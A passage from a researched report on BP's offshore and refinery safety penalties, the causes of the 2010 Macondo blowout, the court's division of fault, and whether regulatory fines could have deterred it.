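| Dec 2000 to Dec 2001 | 16 Sept 2002 | $39,000 | 13 monthly tests of an oil-level sensor missed |
| 15 March 2001 | 9 May 2002 | $23,000 | Electric shock from a badly grounded pressure washer |
| 12–13 June 2001 | 10 Jan 2002 | $20,000 | Low-level safety device bypassed on a separator |
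| 7–10 May 2002 | 9 Jan 2003 | $80,000 | Pressure safety devices bypassed on four producing wells |
| 19 June 2002 | 9 Jan 2003 | $70,000 | Firefighting water below the required pressure |
| 6–9 Aug 2002 | 6 July 2004 | $190,000 | Fire involving a wrongly installed diverter |
| 2 Nov 2002 | 24 Nov 2003 | $25,000 | Crane fell into the Gulf while workers were removing it |
| 4–14 Nov 2002 | 25 Oct 2007 | $41,000 | Competence in well control not verified; no remote controls for diverter valves |
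| 3 Jan 2003 | 23 July 2003 | $20,000 | Underground safety valve in a well blocked |
| 1–18 March 2003 | 3 Feb 2004 | $25,000 | Gas detection bypassed during drilling |
| 10 Feb 2006 | 25 Oct 2006 | $25,000 | Worker fell about 20 feet through an unguarded hole into the Gulf |

ProPublica also counted 12 penalties, worth just under $580,000, and noted that BP earned $5.6 billion in the first quarter of 2010. At that rate, BP took about 13 minutes to earn enough to cover a decade of offshore penalties.

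The list leaves out companies that BP had absorbed but that still operated under their own names. Amoco, which merged with BP in 1998, paid four more penalties between 2000 and 2002, totaling $68,000. Vastar, which BP acquired in 2000, paid three totaling $77,000 for violations after the takeover. One followed a February 2002 fire that forced workers to evacuate a platform. Including both companies brings the total to 19 penalties and $723,000.

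MMS also fined the operator of a platform even when another company's workers were at fault. In February 2005, BP employees working for Tana Exploration bypassed the safety valves on one of Tana's wells. Five days later, the well did not shut down when something went wrong on a connected platform. Pressure burst a pipeline gasket, and gas escaped. Tana paid the $165,000 penalty, so the incident does not appear in BP's record.

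Eight of BP's 12 penalties, totaling $485,000, concerned process safety, so MMS inspectors were finding the kind of fault that can lead to a fire or a blowout. But the penalties did not rise as BP repeated its violations. Between June 2001 and March 2003, MMS caught BP four times with a safety device bypassed or blocked. BP paid $10,000 a day for the first violation and about $1,400 a day for the last. It paid $3,000 for each of the missed sensor tests, the minimum in MMS's penalty guidelines.

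### Two losses of control on one rig

The two penalties most relevant to Macondo concerned the diverter on the *Ocean King*, a rig that BP had hired from Diamond Offshore. A diverter is pipework that sends gas away from a rig if a well starts to flow. Crews use it early in drilling, when the rock near the top of the well may be too weak to hold the pressure if they seal the well.

On 8 August 2002 the *Ocean King* was drilling beside a BP platform in Grand Isle Block 93, off Louisiana. As the crew pulled drill pipe out of the hole, the well began to flow faster and faster. They turned the flow into the diverter and sounded the alarm to evacuate the rig and platform. Then the end of the port diverter pipe blew off. The escaping gas, water, sand and hydrocarbons caught fire, and the flames spread to the rig floor, according to Officer of the Watch's *Blowout and Subsequent Fire On Offshore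 Platform* (2013). No one was hurt, according to Diamond Offshore's *Well Control Incident On Jack-up, No Injuries Sustained* (2002).

MMS had approved a safer diverter design on paper, but the rig started work with a different one, so the review gave no protection. The installed diverter had inadequate supports and extra right-angle turns at the ends of the pipes, and the crew could not direct the gas downwind. Sharp turns are dangerous because fast-moving gas pushes hard against them and the sand it carries wears through the metal.

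BP paid $190,000 for the fire. The penalty covered two violations over four days, for which MMS could legally charge at most $200,000, so in this case the law did limit the punishment.

On 14 November, 14 weeks after the first blowout began, the *Ocean King* lost control of another BP well in the same area. Workers evacuated again, but this time there was no pollution and no one was injured. BP had not verified that workers were trained to carry out their well-control duties competently. The rig also lacked a remote station for operating the valves in the diverter's flow and vent lines. MMS concluded that these violations contributed to the loss of control. The investigation report, published by BOEM, another successor to MMS, discusses the workers' lack of knowledge of the system and the lack of planning for such an event in its account of what led to the evacuation.

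BP paid $41,000 for the second incident, less than a quarter of the penalty for the first. The violations lasted 11 days, so MMS could have charged $275,000 even if it had treated them as a single violation. It probably charged less because the second incident did less damage. But the damage depended partly on luck, and a second loss of control on the same rig was evidence that BP had not learned enough from the first. The second penalty would have been higher under a system of graduated sanctions.

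BP paid most of its offshore penalties within 14 months of the violation, but it took almost two years to pay for the August fire and almost five to pay for the November incident. It made the last payment on 25 October 2007, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas City and Alaska pleas.

### Why BP's Gulf record looked good

BP's offshore safety record in the Gulf in the years before Macondo was "reportedly excellent," according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011). MMS was considering BP for a safety award when the well blew out.

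The penalty tables give some support to this view. BP paid nothing in 2005, 2008 or 2009, or in the first months of 2010. The tables through 2010 list BP penalties for only two violations that occurred after March 2003, both of which led to falls. The second occurred in November 2009, and BP paid the $30,000 penalty after the blowout, according to BOEMRE's *2010 Civil/Criminal Penalties*.

BP's penalty record did not stand out from its competitors'. Offshore companies paid 365 penalties totaling $18.1 million from 2000 to 2009. BP paid 12 of them, which came to about 3% of the money. Chevron and Dominion each paid a single penalty larger than BP's total for the decade. BP was a major producer in the Gulf, so its share of the penalties was probably smaller than its share of the work.

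These figures counted violations that MMS had found and decided to punish. BP counted injuries and spills, and reported in 2009 that the rates of both had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The safety award drew on accident records and inspection results. As at Texas City, good results on such measures were weak evidence about the risk of a major accident.

An accident in the North Sea shows how an injury rate can fail to reflect such a risk. In November 2003, a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane. The day was windy, and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted that it had broken the law by letting pipes corrode and paid a fine of $290,000, half the total of its 12 Gulf penalties. Oberon Houston, a BP engineer who was on the platform, told the commission that the company focused heavily on the safety of individual workers and not on maintaining its facilities.

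### What MMS considered when it approved Macondo

MMS approved BP's exploration plan for Macondo on 6 April 2009, less than four weeks after Judge Rosenthal accepted BP's guilty plea over Texas City. The convictions in Texas and Alaska were public, so MMS could easily have known about them. But its review of the plan covered BP's proposed work at the site, and its later review of the drilling permit covered the design of the well and its equipment. MMS also exempted the plan from a detailed environmental review, as it commonly did for wells in that part of the Gulf.

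MMS probably had the legal power to consider BP's wider record. Its regulations allowed it to remove a company as operator of one or more offshore facilities if the company's performance was unacceptable. The regulations listed accidents, pollution, violations, civil penalties, breaches of lease obligations and "any other relevant factors" as grounds. That last phrase arguably covered a refinery explosion or a pipeline leak.

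Rejecting the Macondo plan on those grounds alone would have been much harder. BP Exploration and Production, which submitted the plan, had not been party to either conviction, and its recent record in the Gulf was good. MMS had to give an operator notice and a chance to respond before disqualifying it, but federal law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on a complete exploration plan. A refusal based on what other BP companies had done in Texas and Alaska would have risked a lawsuit.

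MMS could have used the information in simpler ways, without proving that BP was unfit to operate. It could have inspected BP's rigs more often, or asked BP to show how it had applied the findings from Texas City to its offshore wells.

### Collecting revenue and regulating safety

MMS regulated oil companies' safety, but it also leased them the seabed and collected the government's share of their income. Offshore production brought in billions of dollars a year, while safety penalties brought in about $1 million. If MMS withheld a permit or shut down a platform for safety reasons, it delayed revenue that another part of the agency was supposed to collect.

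This conflict gave MMS a reason to avoid its strongest sanctions, but it is a weaker explanation for the small fines, because a larger fine would not have interrupted production or reduced royalties. The limits Congress set, and MMS's habit of charging well below them, affected the size of the fines more directly.

The government recovered far more from BP over unpaid royalties than over offshore safety. In April 2000 BP paid $32 million to settle claims that it had underpaid royalties on federal and Indian leases, according to Slocum's *Cost of Doing Business*, a list of BP's penalties that Public Citizen published after the blowout. That was about 55 times what BP paid in offshore safety penalties over the following decade. But the Justice Department brought the royalty case under the False Claims Act, which allows much heavier penalties than offshore safety law, so the difference is weak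 evidence about MMS's priorities.

There is better evidence that some MMS inspectors were too close to the industry. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. One inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company. These findings did not concern BP or the office that reviewed the Macondo permits, and much of the conduct was several years old.

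The industry also influenced the rules. OSHA had required process-safety management at refineries since 1992, but MMS had left similar programs offshore largely voluntary. In June 2009, MMS proposed making parts of them mandatory, including hazard analysis and checks on the condition of equipment. BP objected that September, arguing that the voluntary programs were working. MMS had not finished the rule when the Macondo well blew out, so although it could fine BP for a blocked valve or a bypassed alarm, it could not require the company to have a full system for managing the risk of a blowout.

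## Did the blowout come from failures BP had already been punished for?

Mostly it did not. BP's earlier penalties in the United States were for neglected refinery equipment, corroded pipelines and individual offshore violations. Macondo blew out because the cement at the bottom of the well failed, BP's staff misread the test that should have revealed this, and the crew noticed the flow of oil and gas too late. But investigators found some of the same management weaknesses behind the earlier accidents and this one, especially judging safety by injury rates and failing to apply the lessons of past incidents. The sanctions in force in April 2010 did little to correct those weaknesses in BP's drilling business.

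### How the well blew out

By mid-April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon had drilled the Macondo well to 18,360 feet, and BP wanted to seal it so that a smaller rig could later prepare it for production. BP had designed the well and decided how to drill it. Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of the drilling crew, and Halliburton did the cementing. Two BP employees called well site leaders directed the work on board.

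Oil and gas deep underground are under high pressure. While a crew drills, a heavy fluid called mud fills the well, and its weight holds the oil and gas back. If the mud is too light, oil and gas flow into the well, which drillers call a kick, but mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and leaks away. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that the rock at the Macondo well cracked on 9 April and that BP stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of its planned depth.

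Before the rig could leave, BP needed cement to seal the well in place of the mud. Halliburton pumped cement down the last section of steel pipe, or casing, to flow out of the bottom and fill the gap between the steel and the rock. Because BP feared cracking the rock again, it used only about 60 barrels of cement, had Halliburton pump it slowly, and chose a type made lighter with nitrogen bubbles. It also circulated just 350 barrels of mud through the well beforehand, when a full cleaning would have taken 2,760. These choices protected the rock but made a good seal less likely.

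The foamed cement was unstable in several of Halliburton's laboratory tests. The company may have pumped the cement before it had the result of the one test that arguably went well. The crew finished pumping at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April. They had lost no fluid into the rock. BP took this as proof of success and sent home the technicians who had been waiting on the rig to check the cement with acoustic instruments.

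Investigators disagree about how the cement failed. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) suggests that heavy cement sank through the lighter foam and left weak cement inside the bottom of the casing. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), Judge Carl Barbier, who tried the civil cases over the spill, found instead that the casing had broken near the bottom while the crew was trying to close some valves, and that cement then went through the break to the wrong place. He agreed that the foam was unstable but did not think this caused the blowout. On both accounts, oil and gas came up the inside of the casing.

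With the technicians gone, BP had one check left on this cement, the negative-pressure test. The crew reduces the pressure inside the well to simulate the removal of the heavy mud, then closes the pipe and watches the gauge. The cement is holding if the pressure stays at zero, but a rise means fluid is leaking into the well.

The crew began the test at 5 p.m. On the first attempt, they could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 pounds per square inch (psi), and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They reached zero on the next two attempts, but the pressure rose again, to at least 773 psi on the second and 1,400 psi on the third. The well site leaders later said that Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor who died that night, had attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", meaning that mud above a closed valve was pressing on the fluid below. The Commission concluded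 that only a leak could explain the reading.

Don Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, had the crew repeat the test on a narrower pipe called the kill line. After an initial trickle, nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same place, so the readings should have matched. BP had separated the mud from the seawater with an unusual fluid made from leftover material for plugging cracks, and this fluid may have clogged the kill line. At 8 p.m. the well site leaders declared the test a success.

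Two minutes later the crew began replacing the mud in the riser, the 5,000-foot pipe between the seafloor and the rig, with much lighter seawater. BP had chosen to do this before setting a second cement plug higher in the well. While the valves on the seafloor were open, the cement at the bottom of the well was the only physical barrier between the reservoir and the rig.

From about 9:01 p.m. the pressure in the drill pipe rose even though the pumps ran at a constant rate. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes to check the returning fluid for oil, and the pressure rose again when it should have stayed level or fallen. No one seems to have noticed. At about 9:30 the driller saw an odd pressure difference between two pipes and stopped the pumps, but the crew neither checked for flow nor closed the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council found that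 the well had been flowing for more than 50 minutes before anyone noticed.

Mud burst onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43. The crew could have sent the flow overboard through two 14-inch pipes. Instead they sent it to the mud-gas separator, a tank that can remove only small amounts of gas from mud and vents the gas above the rig. The flow overwhelmed the separator, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

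The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seafloor. The crew closed some of the valves, but gas was already in the riser above them. After the explosion they pressed the button that should have cut the drill pipe, sealed the well and released the rig, but the rig stayed attached. An automatic backup also failed. Judge Barbier blamed poor maintenance and found that a well-maintained backup would have sealed the well. The engineers at the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council were less certain, because the preventer's blades could not cut a drill pipe that was off-center. They also thought a working backup would probably not have prevented the first explosions or the deaths, although it might have kept the rig afloat and limited the spill. The rig sank on 22 April, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

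### What investigators had found before

Investigators had criticized BP's management of major hazards for almost a decade by then. Between 29 May and 10 June 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three incidents: a power failure that forced an emergency shutdown, a burst steam main and a refinery fire. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, found that BP's corporate policies set high expectations but the site did not consistently meet them, and that managers at the site and in the wider BP group had not acted early enough as performance declined.

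That October, BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from Grangemouth. The CSB later found that BP had not systematically reviewed its refineries worldwide to make the changes needed after Grangemouth, according to *Lessons Learned*, the final part of the National Commission's report. After the Texas City explosion, the CSB also urged BP to commission an outside review of its refineries. The resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by James Baker, concluded that BP had missed an opportunity after Grangemouth to make lasting changes across the company.

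The table sets these findings beside those from Prudhoe Bay and Macondo. The Grangemouth column follows the Commission's summary of the British investigation.

| Possible common cause | Grangemouth, 2000 | Texas City, 2005 | Prudhoe Bay, 2006 | Macondo, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rates ahead of process safety | Not mentioned | Managers measured and rewarded personal safety | Safety program focused on workplace safety | BP and Transocean's joint safety document covered only personal safety |
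| Cost pressure | Not mentioned | BP sought 25% budget cuts in 1999 and 2005 | Budget targets forced tradeoffs | Several risky decisions saved time |
| Failure to learn from incidents | BP's own task force made sound recommendations | BP did not apply the lessons of Grangemouth across its refineries | BP did not follow up corrosion it found in 1998 | Transocean did not act on findings from a kick in March |
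| Poor reporting of bad news | Not mentioned | Managers did not encourage it | Senior managers harassed corrosion staff, according to a law firm's report | Some of the crew thought colleagues feared reprisals |
| Weak control of change | Not mentioned | BP did not properly assess the safety effects of reorganization and staffing changes | Inspection did not keep up as oil flow slowed | BP kept changing the final procedure without formal review |
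| Weak oversight from above | Managers stepped in too late | Group managers provided ineffective oversight | Neither corrosion unit took responsibility for the lines | No one onshore had to approve the test result |

A table like this makes the accidents look more alike than they were. Most large organizations that have a serious accident had budget pressure and poor communication beforehand, so each similarity needs checking against what happened on the rig.

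### Injury rates and process safety

In 2012, the CSB presented preliminary findings on Macondo, and its investigator Cheryl MacKenzie described an "eerie resemblance" between the blowout and the Texas City explosion, Insurance Journal reported. Contract workers at Texas City had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the refinery exploded. On the day of the blowout, executives were visiting the Deepwater Horizon partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that led to missed work.

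The two celebrations are a coincidence, but the CSB found better evidence that the companies focused on personal safety. The document BP and Transocean wrote to reconcile their safety rules covered only six personal-safety subjects, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection. It did not address a loss of well control. A 2004 Transocean study of major hazards on the rig made 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts or gas in the riser.

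The best-supported common cause is the failure to distinguish personal safety from process safety. The Baker panel told BP in 2007 that its managers did not make this distinction, and three years later the company was still making the same mistake offshore. But Transocean and MMS made it too. The CSB counted 15 safety awards to BP and Transocean and found that the criteria emphasized personal safety.

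Relying on injury rates was only an indirect cause of the blowout on 20 April. If BP had tracked how quickly its rigs responded to kicks, managers might have learned that the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow. But they would still have depended on the people on board to read a pressure gauge correctly.

### Cost pressure

In 2002, after several serious releases, BP considered eliminating the type of equipment that later released the vapor at Texas City. Carolyn Merritt of the CSB told a Senate subcommittee in 2007 that BP decided against it partly because of cost. Oberon Houston, the engineer from the Forties Alpha platform, described a similar pressure in the North Sea. "No one's ever asked to cut corners or take a risk," he told the Commission, but he thought BP's focus on costs often had that result.

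The National Commission listed nine decisions at Macondo that increased the risk of a blowout. Seven saved time, and it was unclear whether the other two did. The Commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly picked a riskier option because it was cheaper. It criticized BP for having no formal way to check that a quicker method was as safe as the one it replaced.

Judge Barbier went further, finding that three of BP's decisions were "profit-driven": drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, skipping the acoustic check on the cement, and using leftover material as the fluid between the mud and the seawater. The motive for the third was to avoid disposal costs. BP would have had to dispose of the unused material as hazardous waste if it brought it ashore, but could legally dump it in the sea once it had gone through the well.

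Some of BP's decisions had reasons other than cost. BP kept the volume of cement low mainly because it feared cracking the rock. It had mixed motives for using six centralizers, the devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP's original design called for at least 16, and Halliburton's modeling also supported using more. John Guide, who led BP's well team, worried that parts of the additional centralizers could come off and jam the casing, but he also complained that they would take ten hours to install.

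The most damaging error had little direct connection to money. Repeating the negative-pressure test would have cost almost nothing compared with a blowout, and the well site leaders had already agreed to one repeat. They seem to have assumed that the well could not be leaking and looked for explanations that fitted that belief.

### Lessons, bad news and changes of plan

A little over a month before the blowout, the same rig had a kick at Macondo, and the crew was slow to respond. BP investigated and discussed the incident informally with Transocean, but the CSB found evidence that Transocean made no changes as a result. The kick was a precursor, meaning a smaller failure or near miss with causes that could also produce a catastrophe. Transocean's failure to learn from it resembles BP's own failure to learn before the Lisburne spill in Alaska.

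Another warning came from the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig in the North Sea. On 23 December 2009 its crew was replacing mud with seawater after a successful negative-pressure test when the barrier failed and mud came up onto the rig floor. The crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation to warn that tested barriers can fail, and on 14 April 2010 it sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs. By its own account, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

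BP had no part in that incident. Fitzsimmons writes in *Macondo and the Presidential Commission* that the rig was working for Shell, and criticizes the British authorities for treating the report as confidential. The report took about eight months to become public. Transocean was therefore mainly responsible for the failure to pass on the lesson.

The Baker panel had faulted BP for accident investigations that did not look for systemic causes. The Commission thought BP's internal report on Macondo had the same limitation. The report spread the responsibility among BP, Halliburton and Transocean. In Oil and Gas Investor's *BP Probe Implicates Macondo Partners*, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, summarized its account as "a series of complex events, rather than a single mistake". The Commission's engineering adviser, Richard Sears, objected that BP seemed to treat the accident as beginning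 at 9:49 p.m. on 20 April, when in some ways it began with the design of the well in early 2009.

The evidence on poor reporting of bad news is weaker. In March 2010 a survey commissioned by Transocean found that 46% of crew members on the Deepwater Horizon thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, but the reviewers rated the rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management. The crew members surveyed were Transocean's employees, and there is no sign that fear kept anyone from speaking up about the test. BP engineer Mark Hafle questioned it in a telephone call with Vidrine that evening.

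The more serious problem was that people did not share important information or did not read what they were sent. In March, Halliburton sent BP laboratory data showing unstable cement but did not comment on it, and the Commission found no evidence that BP looked at the data. Halliburton apparently never reported two other failed tests. Most of the men who ran the negative-pressure test did not know how difficult the cement job had been, although BP's engineers did.

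BP managed change poorly before both accidents, but the kinds of change differed. At Texas City, the CSB criticized how the company handled reorganizations and changes to staffing and policy. At Macondo, the changes were to a work procedure. The CSB found that the plan for sealing the well changed five times in the final week, and it found no record of a formal hazard assessment for any of the changes. The 12 April version had no negative-pressure test. The well site leaders first saw the final version at 10:43 a.m. on the day of the blowout.

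BP had a formal review process for well design but typically did not apply it to changes in procedure during the last days of work. One late change put the second cement plug 3,300 feet below the seafloor, although MMS rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. An MMS official approved the change in under 90 minutes. The deeper plug required the crew to replace more mud with seawater, which put more strain on the cement at the bottom.

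### A BP problem or an industry problem?

The National Commission wrote in *Lessons Learned* that BP's safety lapses "have been chronic". It cited Grangemouth, the Forties Alpha leak, Texas City and Prudhoe Bay, and concluded that BP lacked consistent and reliable ways of managing risk. The case for linking these earlier failures to the blowout is strongest at the parent company, whose group managers were responsible for both drilling and refining. The CSB criticized those managers for poor oversight and for not controlling major hazards.

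Below that level, the people and companies were largely different. BP Exploration and Production held most of the Macondo lease, and BP America Production Company hired the rig. Neither had been convicted over Texas City or Prudhoe Bay. There was at least one personal link. Doug Suttles had run BP Alaska before he took charge of drilling in the Gulf, but he did not make the decisions on the rig that night.

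Contractors also made several of the critical errors. Transocean's crew missed signs that the well was flowing and sent the gas to the separator, and Halliburton supplied cement that had failed the company's own tests. But BP was in overall charge of the well, and the Commission thought BP was in the best position to make the contractors work safely.

The Commission blamed the blowout on systemic failures that extended beyond BP to contractors serving much of the industry, and it warned that it could happen again. Companies in the Gulf reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009. Five are listed under BP's name, and only one of those came after 2002. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The Baker panel had also said in 2007 that the deficiencies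 it found were not limited to BP.

BP had made progress at its refineries as well. On the Baker panel's recommendation, the company appointed an independent expert to monitor its reforms. In his third annual report, he found that BP had met virtually all of its US refining targets for 2009 on schedule, but wrote that "much work remains to be done" before it had fully put the panel's recommendations into practice. Also in 2009, OSHA proposed $87.4 million in penalties at Texas City. The two assessments are compatible because the expert judged BP against its own plans, while OSHA judged it against a legal settlement and a safety standard.

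The progress is evidence that BP learned something, but it is weak evidence about Macondo because the expert was reviewing refineries. The CSB thought that refiners had improved how they measured process safety, but that BP, Transocean, the trade associations and the regulator had not applied the lessons of Texas City to offshore operations.

On balance, BP's record made an accident somewhere in the company more likely, but it gave no particular reason to expect one at a deepwater well. An investigator who had read every report on BP up to 2009 could have predicted that the company would underestimate a major hazard and watch injury figures instead, and would have had good reason to predict the same of Transocean.

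### How the court divided the fault

On 4 September 2014 Judge Barbier assigned 67% of the fault to BP and 30% to Transocean, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*, which left 3% for Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the other two companies negligent, JD Supra reported. "BP" referred to the two subsidiaries that held the lease and hired the rig. The court's summary in *In re* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) expressly excludes the parent company, BP p.l.c.

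The government and BP disagreed about what gross negligence means. The government defined it as an extreme departure from the care the situation required. BP said the person must also have known of the risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to it. Barbier accepted the government's definition, but he also found that BP had acted recklessly, so BP would have lost under its own definition too.

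He first considered the negative-pressure test by itself. BP had classed Macondo as one of its riskier deepwater wells, so its staff had to be especially careful. The test was simple because inconsistent results count as a failure, and every expert at the trial agreed that Vidrine was wrong to pass it. Vidrine later told investigators that the readings looked "squirrely" to him.

Barbier found both Hafle and Vidrine reckless. Hafle, in BP's Houston office, told Vidrine about an hour after the test that those readings meant it could not count as a success. Their call ended at 9:02 p.m., about 36 minutes before oil and gas rose past the blowout preventer, which left enough time to stop and test again. Vidrine instead ordered the work to resume at 9:14, after the pause to check for oil. Hafle could have looked at the well's data on his computer but did not, even though he had expected the cement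 job to go badly.

As an alternative ground, he found that eight negligent acts together amounted to gross negligence. They included misreading the test, skipping the acoustic check on the cement, and letting the crew do several jobs at once when they were supposed to be watching the well.

BP argued that it should not face higher penalties for its employees' misconduct unless the company had authorized or approved it. Barbier rejected this argument. The Clean Water Act had once required the government to show that the owner or operator shared in the misconduct or knew of it, but Congress removed that requirement in 1990. BP asked him to change his findings or hold a new trial, and he refused that November in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order as to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014).

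His ruling is therefore strong evidence that BP was mainly to blame for the blowout, but it does little to show that the blowout continued a pattern. He based his finding of gross negligence on decisions about this one well, and the law did not require him to decide whether BP's senior managers had created the conditions for those decisions.

### What the earlier sanctions covered

No authority had punished BP for the two failures that mattered most at Macondo, the cement and the misread negative-pressure test. MMS had little basis for doing so, because its rules included a general duty to keep wells under control but no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and none at all for negative-pressure tests.

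The closest earlier penalties are the two BP paid after the crew of the *Ocean King* lost control of two wells in 2002. The violations included a badly installed diverter and a failure to verify workers' competence in well control. At Macondo the crew could have diverted the gas overboard but did not, and the Commission found that they had not been adequately trained for such an emergency. In this respect BP had already been penalized for a closely related failure, but the earlier violations were on a different contractor's rig, and the penalties totaled $231,000.

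The sanctions over Texas City and Prudhoe Bay were much larger, but their special conditions, including the few that concerned management, applied only to the refinery and the North Slope.

The Baker panel's recommendations more directly addressed the management failures that reappeared at Macondo, and they applied to BP's board and senior executives as well as its US refineries. But they were not a penalty, and no court or regulator had ordered BP to apply them to drilling. BP could have complied fully with every sanction in force on 20 April 2010, and its staff could still have cemented Macondo the same way, changed the procedure that morning and misread the test.

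## Why did the penalties not prevent the blowout?

BP seems to have underestimated the risk of a deepwater blowout, and no sanction in force required its Gulf business to reduce that risk. In the ten years before the Macondo blowout, BP paid about two days' profit in safety and environmental penalties, which was too little to deter a company of its size. Critics usually blame these small fines, but BP also stood to lose tens of billions of dollars if a deepwater well blew out, and that threat did not prevent the mistakes at Macondo either.

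### The economics of deterrence

*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) summarizes the standard economic theory, in which a potential violator compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a violation does $1 million of harm and regulators catch one violation in four, the fine should be $4 million, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. In general, the fine should be the harm divided by the probability that regulators catch the violation.

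The same reasoning gives a test for whether a company will pay for a safety precaution. It will do so if

C < p × F + r × L

Here C is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance that a regulator penalizes the company for going without it, and F is the penalty. The precaution reduces the chance of an accident by r, and L is what an accident would cost the company.

Prosecutors estimated how much BP saved by neglecting the Texas City refinery and the Alaska pipelines, which allows a rough comparison of its savings and losses. The table counts penalties as part of the loss because in both cases they came only after the accident.

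| | Texas City explosion | Prudhoe Bay leaks |
|---|---|---|
| BP's estimated saving from going without precautions | $25 million | $9 million |
| Penalties for the accident | $71 million | $45 million |
| Other large costs | Over $2 billion in civil settlements | Over $500 million to replace pipelines |
| Reduction in risk that would justify the precautions, counting penalties only | 35 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
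| The same, counting all these costs | 1.2 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |

Penalties alone gave BP only a weak financial reason to take the precautions. But with the other costs included, BP had good financial reason to take them unless it thought they would make almost no difference. The figures are rough. For example, BP would eventually have had to replace some of the old Alaska pipe anyway, so not all of the $500 million was a loss.

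The gap is much wider for an offshore well. MMS could charge at most $35,000 a day for a violation, so a company that skipped a hypothetical $1 million precaution for one day would pay at most 3.5% of what it saved, even if an inspector was certain to notice. BP recorded $40.9 billion in charges for the blowout in 2010, according to its *Annual Financial Report*. With a potential loss that large, the precaution would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a blowout by 1 in 40,900.

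### Were the fines too small?

Marcie Keever of the campaign group Friends of the Earth told ProPublica in 2010 that oil companies had escaped with "mere slaps on the wrist" for breaking offshore safety rules. BP's onshore penalties were larger but still very small for a company of its size.

The main safety and environmental penalties between February 2000 and the blowout add up to about $114 million. That includes:

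- $71.5 million for the Texas City explosion and the fatal accident there in 2004;
- $20 million for the 2006 leaks in Alaska, of which $8 million was restitution and research funding;
- $12 million for air pollution at Texas City;
- $7 million for the Endicott waste dumping;
- $2.4 million for hazards at the Ohio refinery;
- less than $1 million to MMS and the Texas environmental regulator together.

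The total includes the Ohio fine and the air-pollution penalty, assuming BP had paid both by April 2010. It excludes minor state fines and the $303 million propane settlement, which had nothing to do with safety. Some lists of BP's penalties have much larger totals because they include that settlement.

BP earned $102.9 billion for its shareholders from 2005 to 2009, or about $56 million a day. At that rate, it earned the whole $114 million in about two days.

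Comparing fines with profits can be misleading, however, because a rich company has as much reason as a poor one to spend $1 million to avoid a $2 million fine. In the theory, deterrence depends on how the expected fine compares with the cost of the precaution, and most of BP's fines were too small by that measure too.

The more serious objection is that fines were only a small part of what the Texas City explosion cost BP. *Claims Against BP For Texas City Blast Exceed $2B* (Allison, 2008) reported that by March 2008 the company had set aside $2.13 billion for civil claims, up from $1.6 billion. BP had paid more than $2 billion of this by March 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *BP Products to Pay $50M for Illegal Emissions at Texas City Refinery* (2011). The terms of individual settlements were confidential, according to Southeast Texas Record's *Only one BP civil case remains after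 four more settlements*, so outsiders cannot tell how much BP paid for each death or injury.

BP also had to repair the refinery, and by September 2010 it had done about $1.4 billion of corrective work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Largest Single-facility Clean Air Act Penalty*. The repairs, the settlements and the $71 million in fines paid before the blowout add up to nearly $3.5 billion, or about two months of BP's profits. The fines were only 2% of that total.

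Lost production added to BP's costs. In his letter to shareholders in BP's *Annual Report and Accounts 2007* (2008), chief executive Tony Hayward blamed the company's poor results partly on unreliable US refineries. He expected Texas City to recover most of its earning capacity by mid-2008, more than three years after the explosion.

BP therefore had good reason to know that a major accident was expensive. If losing $3.5 billion did not lead the company to manage major hazards well across its whole business, another $100 million in fines probably would not have either.

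But a regulator can fine a company for running a dangerous plant before any accident happens, whereas victims can sue only afterward. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. A regulator can fine the company for using the tank, or wait and fine it if the tank ruptures. Either policy can work in principle, but the fine for using the tank can be much smaller, because it needs to reflect only the expected harm.

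Even so, the offshore limit of $35,000 a day was far too low for a serious violation. Suppose a violation raised the chance of a $41 billion blowout by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm would be $4.1 million, and if inspectors caught one such violation in four, the right fine would be $16.4 million. At the legal maximum, MMS would have needed 469 days of violations to charge that much.

A fine of that size is necessary only if the company does not already expect to pay for the accident. If BP knew it would have to cover the full cost of a blowout, it had enough reason to prevent one without any fine.

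### Could BP have expected to escape the cost of a spill?

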